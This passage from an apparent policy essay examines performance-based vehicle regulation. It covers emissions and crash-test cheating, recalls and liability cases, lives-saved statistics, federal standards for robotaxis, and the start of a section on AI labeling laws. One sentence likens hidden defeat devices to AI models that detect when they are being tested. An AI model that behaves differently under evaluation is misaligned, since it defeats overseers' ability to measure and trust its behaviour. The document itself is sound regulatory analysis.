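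Coglianese gives other examples in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review. New Zealand's performance-based building rules contributed to a crisis of leaks and mold in nearly 90,000 buildings, and prosecutors in Atlanta charged about a dozen educators with cheating on their pupils' tests. All these cases are failures, so they show how performance standards go wrong but not how often.

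Such cases of cheating are also a weak argument for mandating specific devices instead. Volkswagen's American diesels had the catalysts and other hardware needed to clean the exhaust, but the software made less use of them. An inspector enforcing a design mandate would have found every part in place. When software controls how well a device works, someone has to test its performance under either kind of rule. Coglianese wants regulators to plan how they will monitor performance standards, and does not propose abandoning them.

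### What makes cheating harder

The simplest countermeasure is to ban defeat devices. American law defines one as a feature that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and weakens the pollution controls in normal driving. It exempts features that protect the engine, that help it start, or that operate mainly in conditions the test covers. Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016), in *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*, found almost the same words in European law. But American makers also had to list and justify each such feature when applying for approval, and Europe had no such procedure. Volkswagen's representatives told a British parliamentary committee that European law did not forbid a car from recognizing a test, and that the exhaust gas recirculation system was not part of the pollution controls.

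A ban on defeat devices requires some paperwork from honest companies, and the regulator needs engineers who can judge whether a feature protects the engine. The ban also doesn't help the regulator find a device that the maker has hidden. Volkswagen broke the American ban for nearly seven years. Reading the software can help, and Contag and colleagues built a program that found possible defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions of the engine software. But the program looked for a device they already understood. A premium car can contain 100 million lines of code, and finding an unknown trick in it would take far more work. The same difficulty arises with AI models that can detect when someone is testing them.

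Measuring emissions on the road, as the West Virginia researchers did, gives the software no published pattern to recognize. But traffic, weather and hills change from one trip to the next, so Japan's ministry, which tests diesel cars this way, allows them to exceed the laboratory limit by a set margin, which a maker can exploit. Road measurement has no real equivalent for crash protection, because a regulator can't crash cars on public roads and has to wait for accidents to happen.

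Regulators can also keep a test secret or vary it. In September 2015, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices. It began testing every 2015 and 2016 diesel car model on the American market. Less than seven weeks after first accusing Volkswagen, it accused the company of using a second device, in the 3.0-liter engines. A company cannot tune a car to a test it has never seen, but this secrecy also prevents honest companies from checking their cars against the test.

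Keeping test details secret is a legal problem for NHTSA as well as a practical one, because the Safety Act requires objective standards. The Sixth Circuit rejected the 1971 airbag rule because it specified the test dummy too vaguely, and makers would know even less about a wholly secret test. EPA's extra tests raised less difficulty because they checked for something already illegal and did not set a new limit. International agreements are another reason to publish tests. Japan and many other countries accept each other's approvals under a 1958 treaty, which prescribes test conditions in detail so that an approval means the same everywhere. The Japanese panel warned that if Japan alone departed from those rules, other countries might refuse its cars.

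A partial solution is to publish a range of conditions and let the regulator test anywhere within it. NHTSA already does this with the speed and angle of its frontal crash test. The standard remains objective because a maker knows every test the car might face, though the maker has to pay for more testing and allow a wider safety margin. A car may still do badly just outside the range. IIHS has more freedom because its ratings are not law. It issued ratings 16 months after publishing its passenger-side study.

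NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers, which prevents a maker from preparing a special car for the test. These cars have the same airbag control unit that customers get, so the maker cannot substitute a timer for it. But NHTSA destroys a car in every crash test and can afford to test only some models, and customers may own thousands of cars of a given model by the time NHTSA tests it. Buying from dealers would also have failed to catch Volkswagen, because its software was in the cars on sale and would have detected the laboratory test. To catch both kinds of cheating, a regulator has to put ordinary production cars through tests that their software was not programmed to detect.

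To save money, IIHS lets makers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests if the car already has a good driver-side rating. It runs occasional tests to check their results. Daihatsu's record suggests that this arrangement depends heavily on those checks. The Japanese panel wants the ministry to test cars taken from production lines, to do so more often at companies with weak internal controls, and to make those companies pay more of the cost. Japan had already introduced unannounced inspections because makers had sent unqualified inspectors away from the production line on days when officials visited.

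After the Daihatsu findings, the ministry also told 85 companies to check whether they had run improper tests too. Toyota reported problems with seven models, including crash tests in which a timer fired the airbags, and said in July 2024 that it had found no others. Government inspectors then visited the company and found violations in seven more models.

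## Recalls, lawsuits and the measurement of lives saved

A car can pass every required test honestly and still kill people in a way that no test covers. When that happens, NHTSA can seek a recall if the car has a safety defect, and injured people can sue the maker.

### Defects and who must prove them

A maker that learns of a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five days, notify the owners and repair the cars free of charge. The same duties apply when a car fails a federal standard, but a car can be defective without breaking any standard.

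The Safety Act does not specify how often a part must fail before it counts as defective. The federal appeals court in Washington addressed that question in two cases that General Motors lost in the 1970s. In the 1975 case, the company blamed broken truck wheels on owners who had overloaded their trucks with campers. The court held that manufacturers must expect some overloading and that NHTSA did not have to find the engineering cause. Saylor's law review article *The Road to Transportation Justice* quotes the definition that courts now use, under which a vehicle is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". In the 1977 case, a steering part had snapped in old Cadillacs, usually at low speed and with few injuries. The court held that losing the steering is dangerous in itself, so NHTSA does not have to wait for people to be hurt.

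If a company refuses to recall a car, the government has to prove the defect in court. The company can argue that the failures are too few to matter or that owners caused them through unforeseeable misuse. Mashaw and Harfst consider the government's burden very light compared with that of defending a new standard, and companies seldom contest recalls. The Congressional Research Service reports that manufacturers began 947 of the 1,039 recalls in 2016 without a NHTSA finding.

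NHTSA lost one important case, over General Motors' X-cars, compact cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early in braking. The agency could not point to a broken part and relied on drivers' complaints, which its own publicity may have encouraged. In 1988 the appeals court found that the cars were no worse than comparable models. If every maker's brakes locked too easily, NHTSA would have to write a standard, because a recall can only bring a bad car up to the industry's usual level.

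### The pickups with fuel tanks outside the frame

General Motors built millions of full-size pickups in the 1973 to 1987 model years with fuel tanks outside the steel rails of the frame. Ford put its tanks between the rails. In a side crash, the other vehicle could crush a General Motors tank before hitting the frame.

Standard 301 limits how much fuel may leak after a crash test. Its side test used a barrier moving at 20 mph. The General Motors trucks passed that test once it applied to pickups in the late 1970s, but many side crashes on the road were more violent. Safety groups petitioned for a recall in 1992, NHTSA asked for one in 1993, and the company refused. In October 1994 Transportation Secretary Federico Peña announced an initial finding that the trucks were defective. He said about 150 people had burned to death in side crashes they would otherwise have survived.

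General Motors sued, arguing that the government could not set a limit for fuel leaks and then call a truck that met it defective because of fuel leaks. The government answered that a standard is a minimum and that a truck can meet it and still be unreasonably dangerous. The two sides settled in December 1994 without a court deciding the question. General Motors agreed to spend more than $51 million on safety programs, including burn research and child seats for poor families, and NHTSA closed the case without a recall. Peña argued that the programs would save more lives than years of litigation. Safety groups replied that the money did nothing for people still driving the trucks.

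A victory in court would have achieved less than those groups hoped, because the law then required free repairs only for vehicles sold in the previous eight years, and most of the trucks were older than that. Congress has since extended the period to 15 years.

Even a recall that covers every car leaves many unrepaired, because owners have to bring them in. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of recalls from 2013 to 2015, which found that owners had 67 percent of the vehicles repaired when a recall covered fewer than 10,000, but 49 percent when it covered more than a million.

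NHTSA also has to learn of the defect. In some General Motors cars of the 2000s, the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and kept the airbags from inflating. The company recalled 2.2 million cars over this in 2014, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA concluded that General Motors had withheld information about engineering changes, and that its own staff had failed to follow up on trends in the agency's data. A lawsuit did much to expose the defect. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, compared old and new switches and found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number.

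### Suing over a car that met the standard

Under the Safety Act, complying with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". A jury may therefore find that a careful manufacturer would have done more than the standard required. In 1993 a jury in Atlanta awarded $105 million to the parents of a teenager who burned to death in one of the General Motors pickups. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the company later settled.

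The Act also bars states from setting a standard for any aspect of performance that a federal standard covers, unless the state standard is identical. A verdict that a car should have had an airbag looks much like a state rule requiring airbags, so courts had to decide how to reconcile the two provisions.

Alexis Geier hit a tree in 1992 while driving a 1987 Honda Accord. She was wearing her seat belt but was badly hurt, and she sued Honda for not fitting an airbag. Standard 208 required passive restraints in only 10 percent of a manufacturer's 1987 cars, so Honda could lawfully sell hers without an airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her 5–4.

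The majority agreed that the ban on state standards did not cover her lawsuit, because Congress had expressly preserved common-law liability. But a state may not obstruct the purposes of a federal rule, and Justice Breyer found that the Department of Transportation had wanted manufacturers to introduce a mixture of devices gradually. The department hoped this would show which devices worked, lower costs and avoid another public backlash like the one over the seat-belt interlock. A state-law duty to fit airbags in every 1987 car would have obstructed that plan.

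Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the standard let Honda put airbags in all its cars, so liability that encouraged it to do so would hardly obstruct a safety law. He also thought the majority had inferred too much from the department's explanations, since the text of the rule did not exempt makers from lawsuits. The majority had better evidence about what the department wanted in 1984, but its decision meant that an injured driver could not sue over a choice the government had left to the maker.

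*Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011) concerned another choice in Standard 208. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while sitting in an aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan, wearing only a lap belt. Other people in the van had lap and shoulder belts and survived. NHTSA had required shoulder belts beside the windows but let makers choose between lap belts and lap-and-shoulder belts for inner rear seats. Mazda argued that, as in *Geier*, a lawsuit would take that choice away.

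All eight justices who took part rejected the argument. NHTSA had left the choice open mainly because shoulder belts for inner seats cost more and would save few people, not because it wanted a mixture of belts, and it did not object to carmakers fitting them. Agencies weigh costs in almost every rule, so if a judgment about cost were enough to block a lawsuit, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum. The government had also told the Court that such lawsuits would not interfere with its rule, whereas in *Geier* it had supported Honda.

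If a rule lets manufacturers choose how to comply, people can therefore usually still sue over a manufacturer's choice. The exception is when the agency wanted a variety of methods for its own sake, and a court may have to infer that intention from documents many years old.

### Working out what a device does

Recalls and lawsuits deal with particular cars. NHTSA uses the Fatality Analysis Reporting System to learn whether the standards as a whole save lives. The system covers every crash on a public road in the United States since 1975 in which someone died within 30 days, and it records the vehicles, the type of crash, where people sat and whether they wore belts. But it leaves out crashes that everyone survived, so it doesn't directly record the people a device saved.

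NHTSA's statisticians get around this by comparing crashes that a device should affect with crashes that it should not. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, gives the example of electronic stability control, which should prevent many rollovers but make little difference when another driver causes a collision on a dry road. Those collisions serve as the comparison. The counts below are for the same passenger car models before and after they received the device.

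| | Fatal crashes that began with a rollover | Comparison crashes | Rollovers per comparison crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three model years without the device | 353 | 1,437 | 0.2457 |
| First three model years with it | 98 | 986 | 0.0994 |

The raw fall from 353 to 98 proves little, because the newer cars had spent less time on the road. The comparison crashes correct for that. If the newer cars had rolled over at the old ratio, their 986 comparison crashes would have gone with about 242 fatal rollovers. They had 98, so the estimated reduction is

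$$1-\frac{98/986}{353/1437}=1-\frac{0.0994}{0.2457}\approx 0.60$$

or 60 percent, with confidence bounds of 49 and 68 percent. The method would give too low a figure if stability control also prevented some of the comparison crashes. It would give too high a figure if something else that reduces rollover deaths arrived in the same model year. Kahane therefore left out models that gained rollover airbags at the same time.

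Seat belts need a different comparison because belted and unbelted people can ride in the same model. NHTSA's analysts look at fatal crashes in which a car had a driver and a front passenger, and use one person's risk of death as a baseline for the other's. The severity of the crash affects both people, so it largely cancels out.

### From one device to 613,501 lives

The next step is to work backwards from recorded deaths. Suppose that 381 belted drivers died in head-on collisions in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns. NHTSA's evaluations found that airbags reduce such deaths by 25.3 percent, so without airbags there would have been 381 ÷ 0.747, or 510. Belts reduce them by 42 percent, so without airbags or belts there would have been 879. The steering columns reduce them by 12.1 percent, so without any of the three devices there would have been 1,000. The devices therefore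 saved an estimated 619 other drivers.

Kahane calls this inference "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the survivors. The inference is sound if the percentages are. The order of the steps does not change the total, but it changes how much credit each device gets. Kahane removes the newest device first, which gives belts 369 of the 619 lives. Removing belts first would give them only 276. For the same reason, the report credits belts with 15,485 lives in 2012, while NHTSA's official figure for that year is 12,174.

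The method gives 613,501 lives saved by the end of 2012 when applied to every recorded death and extended back to 1960 with a further estimate.

| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 15,485 |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 79,989 | 2,407 |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 2,930 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 | 1,127 |
| Safer instrument panels and head-impact padding | 34,477 | 1,350 |
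| Side-impact protection, including side airbags | 32,288 | 1,512 |
| Dual brake cylinders and front disc brakes | 18,350 | 482 |
| Child seats | 9,891 | 357 |
| Bonded windshields | 9,853 | 271 |
| Electronic stability control | 6,169 | 1,362 |
| Stronger roofs | 4,913 | 122 |
| Reflective tape on heavy trailers | 2,660 | 161 |
| Rollover airbags | 178 | 43 |
| Better fuel systems for rear impacts | 26 | 9 |
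| **Total** | **613,501** | **27,621** |

Stability control ranks low only because few cars had it before 2012. The fuel-system figure covers an upgrade that began in 2005. The model includes a technology only if NHTSA has found a statistically significant reduction in deaths. It does not include the 1970s fuel-leak tests that the General Motors pickups passed.

Belts account for more than half of the total, largely because state laws got people to wear them. From 1960 to 2012, the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 percent. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology alone would have cut it by 56 percent, and that everything else, including better roads, medicine and an older population of drivers, would have cut it by 57 percent. The two effects multiply, leaving 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19 percent, of the original rate.

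The latest update raises the total to more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019, almost entirely because it adds seven more years of data. NHTSA's announcement, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits all of these lives to its standards, but the research behind it separates out the lives saved by equipment that makers fitted voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that safety technologies saved 40,099 people in 2019. It attributes 12,376 of them to voluntary equipment and the other 27,723, or 69 percent, to federal requirements. As with stability control, this split depends on a guess about what makers would have done without a rule.

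The technologies cost about $1.05 trillion over those 52 years, in 2019 dollars. Simons and colleagues value the benefits at $17.3 trillion if they include lost quality of life, with each avoided death valued at about $11.3 million. If they count only economic losses such as wages, medical care and damaged cars, the benefits fall to $3.7 trillion. The benefits exceed the costs either way, but most of the $17.3 trillion comes from the value placed on life itself.

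### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

These estimates assume that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed that in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He reasoned that a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to be careful, and may drive faster to save time. Regulation would then protect people in cars but cause more crashes and endanger pedestrians. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965 and used it to project the rates to 1972 without regulation. He found that actual deaths were no lower than projected, but had shifted from people in cars towards pedestrians.

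The early data could not settle the question because few cars had all the new equipment by 1972, and a projection across seven years depends heavily on which trends the model includes. Robert Crandall and John Graham used data from later years in a 1984 study and found some signs of riskier driving, but the protection outweighed it. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied state seat-belt laws and found that higher belt use reduced deaths in cars without a detectable increase among people outside them, though they estimated fewer lives saved than NHTSA did.

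Drivers do seem to adjust to some devices. In a trial with Munich taxis, cabs with antilock brakes crashed about as often as cabs without them. Observers who did not know which cabs had antilock brakes saw rougher driving in those cabs. Drivers can feel antilock brakes work, but they would notice a collapsing steering column only in a crash. Peltzman's effect is therefore likely to be strongest for devices that change how a car handles.

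NHTSA's method is better at detecting this effect for some devices than for others. If stability control had made drivers reckless, they would have had more rollovers, and the 60 percent reduction would have been smaller. But the estimate for belts compares people who are already in a fatal crash, so it would leave out any extra crashes that belted drivers caused. Studies of whole states, such as Cohen and Einav's, include those crashes, and they suggest that the official figure for belts is somewhat high but that the benefit is real.

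Kahane also cautions that, without safer cars, deaths in cars and light trucks might have climbed towards 61,000 a year, and the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing. Those measures would have saved some of the 613,501 people anyway.

### Are recalls worth the money?

Nobody has made a comparable estimate for recalls. Mashaw and Harfst put the cost of recalls at roughly $4 billion a year, including losses in companies' share prices, and call the benefits "mysterious and dubious". Vehicle failures not due to poor maintenance caused less than 1 percent of crashes in 2014, and most recalls involve no known death or injury.

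At $11.3 million a life, spending $4 billion a year on recalls is worthwhile if it prevents roughly 355 deaths a year, or about 1 percent of the 32,744 road deaths in 2014. Counting prevented injuries would lower that threshold. Recalls may meet it even though defects cause a small share of crashes, because that share counts only the failures that remain after makers have repaired millions of cars. The threat of a recall may also make companies design parts more carefully. Recalls are in a stronger position in court than NHTSA's standards, but the evidence for them is weaker. Their benefits are conjectures, while NHTSA has measured the effects of its main standards in crash data.

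### People outside the car

Of the 613,501 people in Kahane's estimate of lives saved, only 2,936 were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Saylor argues that this reflects a choice to treat car safety as protection for the buyer, although the Safety Act is meant to protect the public. NHTSA had studied the danger of tall, heavy vehicles to pedestrians since the mid-1970s. Yet the only standard it had issued specifically to protect pedestrians in a collision banned protruding wheel nuts and hubcaps, and that standard is no longer in force.

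In 2003 a Senate committee heard that rollovers and collisions between mismatched vehicles each killed about 2,000 people a year. Congress ordered the rulemaking that led to mandatory stability control to address rollovers, which mainly threaten the people inside an SUV. For mismatched collisions, which mainly threaten people in the smaller car, NHTSA accepted a voluntary agreement among automakers to make their vehicles more compatible. By 2016, SUVs were still 28 percent more likely than cars to kill the occupants of a car they hit, and pickups were 158 percent more likely.

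Recalls cannot solve the problem of tall hoods, as Saylor points out. A tall hood is not a part that fails, and every large pickup has one, so it would hardly count as a defect under the X-car decision. Safety ratings are a weak remedy because buyers care most about protecting their own families.

The total is lopsided partly because most people who die on American roads are in vehicles, and belts and airbags protect only occupants. Pedestrian deaths fell from about 7,500 in 1975 to 4,100 in 2009, so the long emphasis on occupants did not produce the steady increase that Peltzman's theory might suggest. But by 2019 pedestrian deaths had risen by more than half. Saylor blames the spread of SUVs and pickups, whose tall, blunt fronts make a collision more deadly. That is probably part of the cause, but most of the increase came after dark, which taller hoods do not obviously explain.

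NHTSA has since begun to address pedestrian safety. Its 2024 rule on automatic braking covers pedestrians, and in September 2024 it proposed a test of how hard a vehicle's hood strikes a pedestrian's head. It estimated that the test would save 67 lives a year.

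## Standards written for a human driver

NHTSA's estimates of lives saved, and the standards behind them, all concern cars with a human driver. Many of those standards set a performance test but describe it in terms of a driver's seat, pedals, mirrors and a steering wheel, all of which the maker of a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) may want to leave out. NHTSA has evaluated 81 standards to find which ones cause problems for vehicles with an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving.

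### A brake test that needs a foot

Standard 135 covers the brakes of cars and light trucks, and its main test looks like a typical performance standard. A car traveling at 100 km/h (62 mph) on a surface of specified grip must stop within 70 meters (230 feet). The tester makes six stops, and the car passes if at least one is within that distance.

eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* nevertheless assumes a pedal in at least three places. It requires a foot control for the service brakes, the ones that slow the car in ordinary driving. It measures stopping distance from the point where someone applies force to that control. It also caps the force on the pedal at 500 newtons (112 pounds), presumably so that most people can press hard enough.

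A robotaxi without a brake pedal might stop in half the permitted distance, but its maker still could not certify it, because the standard requires a foot control. Deleting those words would not solve the problem, because the test measures stopping distance from the moment the driver presses the pedal. When NHTSA issued the standard in 1995, every car had a pedal, so the requirement excluded none of them. Like the force limit on steering assemblies, it became a design mandate only when engineers came up with a different design.

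### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA began with crash protection. In 2022 it updated 13 crashworthiness standards and defined "manually operated driving controls", a term its later proposals depend on, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In a car without such controls, the left front seat now counts as a passenger seat, so its occupant must get the protection required for a passenger. The manufacturer also does not have to install a steering wheel just to comply with the rules for one.

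In June 2026 NHTSA proposed a similar change for brakes. Cars with pedals would keep the present test. For cars without them, the measurement would start when the automated driving system sends its electronic command to brake, as Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The 70-meter limit would stay the same. The command would have to come from equipment on board rather than from a signal outside the vehicle. The brake warning light, which currently must be in the driver's view, would have to be visible from every seat.

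The proposal would also remove the design requirement that parking brakes in ordinary cars work by friction. NHTSA would still require the brake to hold the car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes, with a mechanical part keeping it engaged.

NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days, to August 26, 2026, and has not yet issued a final rule. Until it does, the foot control remains required, as Sidley points out. The agency is working through other standards in the same way.

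| Standard | What it assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 13 crashworthiness standards | A driver's seat and steering wheel | Amended in 2022 |
| 102, gear selection | A driver who needs to see which gear the car is in | Change proposed March 2026 |
| 103 and 104, defrosters and wipers | A driver who looks through the windshield | Change proposed March 2026 |
| 110, tire information | A "driver's side" on which to put the label | Change proposed April 2026 |
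| 135, brakes | A foot on a pedal | Change proposed June 2026 |
| 101, 108, 111 and 126: controls, lamps, mirrors and stability control | A driver who uses the controls, lamp switches, mirrors and steering wheel | Changes planned |
| 201 and 208, sun visors and warning labels | A driver who needs shade and reads warnings | Changes planned |

### One company with an exemption and one without

A maker that does not want to wait can apply for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds. One is the special exemption, which covers research, demonstrations and similar uses. Between 2016 and 2025 NHTSA issued special exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, and in April 2025 it made them available for vehicles built in the United States.

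A company that wants to run a business needs a general exemption, the kind the Tenth Circuit thought would give inventors a way around the antilock brake rule. A maker can seek one on four grounds: financial hardship, help in developing a new safety feature, help in developing a low-emission vehicle, or that compliance would keep it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA must publish the application, take comments and explain its decision.

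Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, at first certified its vehicles itself, without an exemption. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating whether they met the standards. According to Just Auto, the agency closed that investigation when it granted Zoox a demonstration exemption in 2025, on condition that the company remove or conceal its claims of compliance.

NHTSA (2026) then granted Zoox a general exemption from parts of eight standards, on the basis that its vehicles are as safe overall as compliant ones. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox may carry paying passengers but may not sell the vehicles to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption or change the operating conditions as the technology develops.

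The equal-safety test works best where a standard supplies a benchmark. Engineers can compare a camera with a mirror, but no standard sets how well a compliant car must drive. Morrison, NHTSA's head, told Carrier Management (2026) that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but added that the agency still wanted to make sure the vehicle would drive appropriately.

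Tesla has no such exemption for its Cybercab. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service with a few of these cars in Austin, Texas. Tesla had certified that they met every applicable standard, but it holds that the rules on manual controls do not apply to them, according to DaSilva (2026) in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the agency will examine how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

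Tesla's position on brakes looks weak. Standard 135 applies to passenger cars with no exception for driverless ones, and NHTSA would hardly need to propose dropping the pedal requirement if it did not apply to them. Tesla may have a better argument than claiming the requirement does not apply, since NHTSA says in its notice only that the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls". *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 21 questions contains no information, so the public cannot judge Tesla's argument.

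### The missing driving test

Even the revised brake test would show only that a car can stop when its computer commands it to. The measurement would begin with the command, so it would leave out the time the system takes to detect a child in the road. At 100 km/h, a half-second delay adds 14 meters to the stopping distance. The present test also leaves out a human driver's reaction time, but states license human drivers separately.

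As of December 2026, no federal safety standard tests how well an automated system drives. The standard for automatic emergency braking covers only a few kinds of imminent collision. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on a standard that would test automated driving. In July it announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the first such standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

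The option closest to existing standards is a fixed set of test scenarios. A laboratory could have a pedestrian step out from behind a parked van, or another car cut in, and check whether the vehicle avoids a collision. Such a test would be repeatable enough to count as objective under the Safety Act.

But driving varies too much for a short list of scenarios to cover. A scenario with ten variables, such as speed, light and the pedestrian's path, and five values for each has almost 10 million combinations. Makers could also train their software on the published cases. To limit this, NHTSA could publish ranges and choose the exact conditions itself, as it does for frontal crashes. Computer simulation could cover far more combinations than a test track, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated sensors and pedestrians matched real ones. A scenario test can reliably identify an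 incompetent system, but passing one is weaker evidence that a system is safe.

Crash rates avoid the problem of choosing scenarios because the road supplies them. Human drivers in the United States are involved in somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that an automated system's rate is below 1 per 100 million. If the true rate were exactly that high, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be $e^{-m/10^8}$. The fleet must drive far enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

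$$e^{-m/10^8}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=10^8\times\ln 20\approx 300\text{ million miles}$$

That mileage is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. A system that was actually 20 percent safer than the benchmark would have to drive nearly 7 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of showing it at the same level of confidence, and about 54 people would die over that distance.

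An exempt fleet could barely drive enough miles to reach the smallest of these figures. If Zoox added vehicles steadily up to its limit, and each covered 50,000 miles a year, they would drive about 250 million miles in the two years. By then the company would have changed the software many times, and miles driven by an old version are weak evidence about a new one that behaves differently. The national average is also an unfair benchmark for a robotaxi that stays on slow city streets in good weather. Such a robotaxi should have fewer deaths per mile, because the average includes rural highways and drunk drivers.

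Less serious crashes are more frequent, so testing for them takes fewer miles. For an event that happens once per million miles, 3 million miles without one would be enough. But a system could be good at avoiding minor collisions and still make a rare, fatal mistake. Reporting is another difficulty. NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems from mid-June to the end of 2025, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the miles driven.

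Crash data can more easily show that a system is dangerous than that it is safe. A system ten times as deadly as the benchmark would have a 95 percent chance of killing someone within 30 million miles. Three deaths in that distance would be strong evidence that a system is worse than the benchmark, since a system at the benchmark would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of causing that many. Crash rates are therefore useful for deciding when to take vehicles off the road, but they come too late for deciding whether to allow those vehicles on the road in the first place.

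The first step can be a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A maker might argue that its robotaxi can handle a certain city at up to 40 mph, list the hazards there, and present simulations, track tests and supervised driving to show that it has dealt with each. A reviewer can then look for hazards the maker has missed. Requiring a safety case is a form of management-based rule, and it has the usual weakness that the regulator must be able to distinguish a good analysis from one that is merely long.

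The United Nations body for vehicle rules took this approach on June 24, 2026, when it adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving and a companion UN regulation. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favor. The draft that NHTSA had put out for comment covered the system's driving and its interactions with users. It also required a valid safety case, a safety management system at the manufacturer, a credible testing environment and monitoring after deployment. Test results and later experience on the road can therefore show that a manufacturer's documents are wrong.

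A 2022 European Union regulation already took a similar approach. An approval authority examines the maker's safety management and safety case and has the vehicle tested before it goes on sale. The regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which at an average of 30 mph is one per 300 million miles. By the calculation above, a maker would need some 900 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate, so an authority has to accept other evidence.

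American law makes it hard to copy the European procedure. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no official would review a safety case before sale, and NHTSA acknowledges that a driving standard will need objective test procedures. The agency could write the scenario tests and perhaps some reporting duties into a standard, but requiring a safety case to persuade an expert would probably need a new law.

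### Whether to remove the old rules first

NHTSA wants to drop the requirement for manual controls now and finish the driving standard later. Its best argument is that the pedal rule never tested automated driving. A robotaxi that keeps its wheel and pedals, like Waymo's converted Jaguars, can already carry passengers without passing a federal driving test or getting an exemption. The rule holds back only companies that design vehicles without a pedal, however well those vehicles drive. The pedal may even be dangerous, since a passenger could press it by accident and interfere with the system. NHTSA recognizes this risk, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

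In 2024, General Motors ended work on the Origin, a driverless vehicle without some manual controls, partly because it did not know whether regulators would allow the vehicle, TTNews reports. An exemption for 2,500 vehicles a year is enough for a trial but gives a large manufacturer little reason to build a factory. NHTSA still has power over defects. From June 2025 to July 2026, its follow-up of crash reports on automated and driver-assistance systems contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls.

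The case for waiting to amend the standards rests on the conditions that companies must accept to get an exemption. Because its vehicle breaks the old rules, Zoox had to publish an application, show equal overall safety, report problems and operate within limits that NHTSA can tighten. This comes close to European approval, and no other federal procedure requires it of a commercial robotaxi. NHTSA says that once it has amended the standards, individual exemptions may no longer be necessary. Zoox could then certify its own vehicles without meeting these conditions.

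NHTSA had also proposed a voluntary oversight program, AV STEP, in which companies would have accepted reporting duties and independent assessment in exchange for possible exemptions. On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP because it expected few companies to join. The carmakers' association had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefit for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit safety group, by contrast asked NHTSA to make the program mandatory, arguing that unproven technology should not operate on public roads.

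Requiring a pointless pedal to preserve those conditions is a poor way to regulate driving, because the conditions don't apply to robotaxis that have one. But dropping the requirement before a substitute is in place has a real drawback, which grows the longer the gap lasts. The research consortium alone is due to run until about 2029, and NHTSA has often taken years to turn research into a rule. Crash reporting should continue in the meantime, because the agency plans to write it into its regulations. Unless NHTSA or Congress creates a substitute, though, a company would no longer need federal approval before putting a pedal-free robotaxi on the road.

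## How current AI laws divide between safeguards, evaluations and procedures

No American law in force requires a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) to pass a test before release, just as no federal law requires a robotaxi to pass a driving test. Existing AI laws mostly require either a particular safeguard or a written plan for managing risk. Proposals in Congress differ over whether to also require certain results, and over who would judge those results.

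### Required safeguards

Among AI rules, those on marking AI-generated content most resemble vehicle rules about a specific part. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company whose system generates text, sound, images or video must mark the output so that a machine can detect that it is artificial. The company may choose the method, such as a watermark hidden in the pixels or a record attached to the file. The Act requires the mark to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but sets no numerical threshold for its performance.

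China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, are more specific than Europe's. They require one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata, and a national standard prescribes the form of both. An inspector can check these labels against the standard, much as a mechanic could check the diameter of a sealed-beam headlamp, whereas someone checking a European watermark must first decide how much cropping or compression it should survive.

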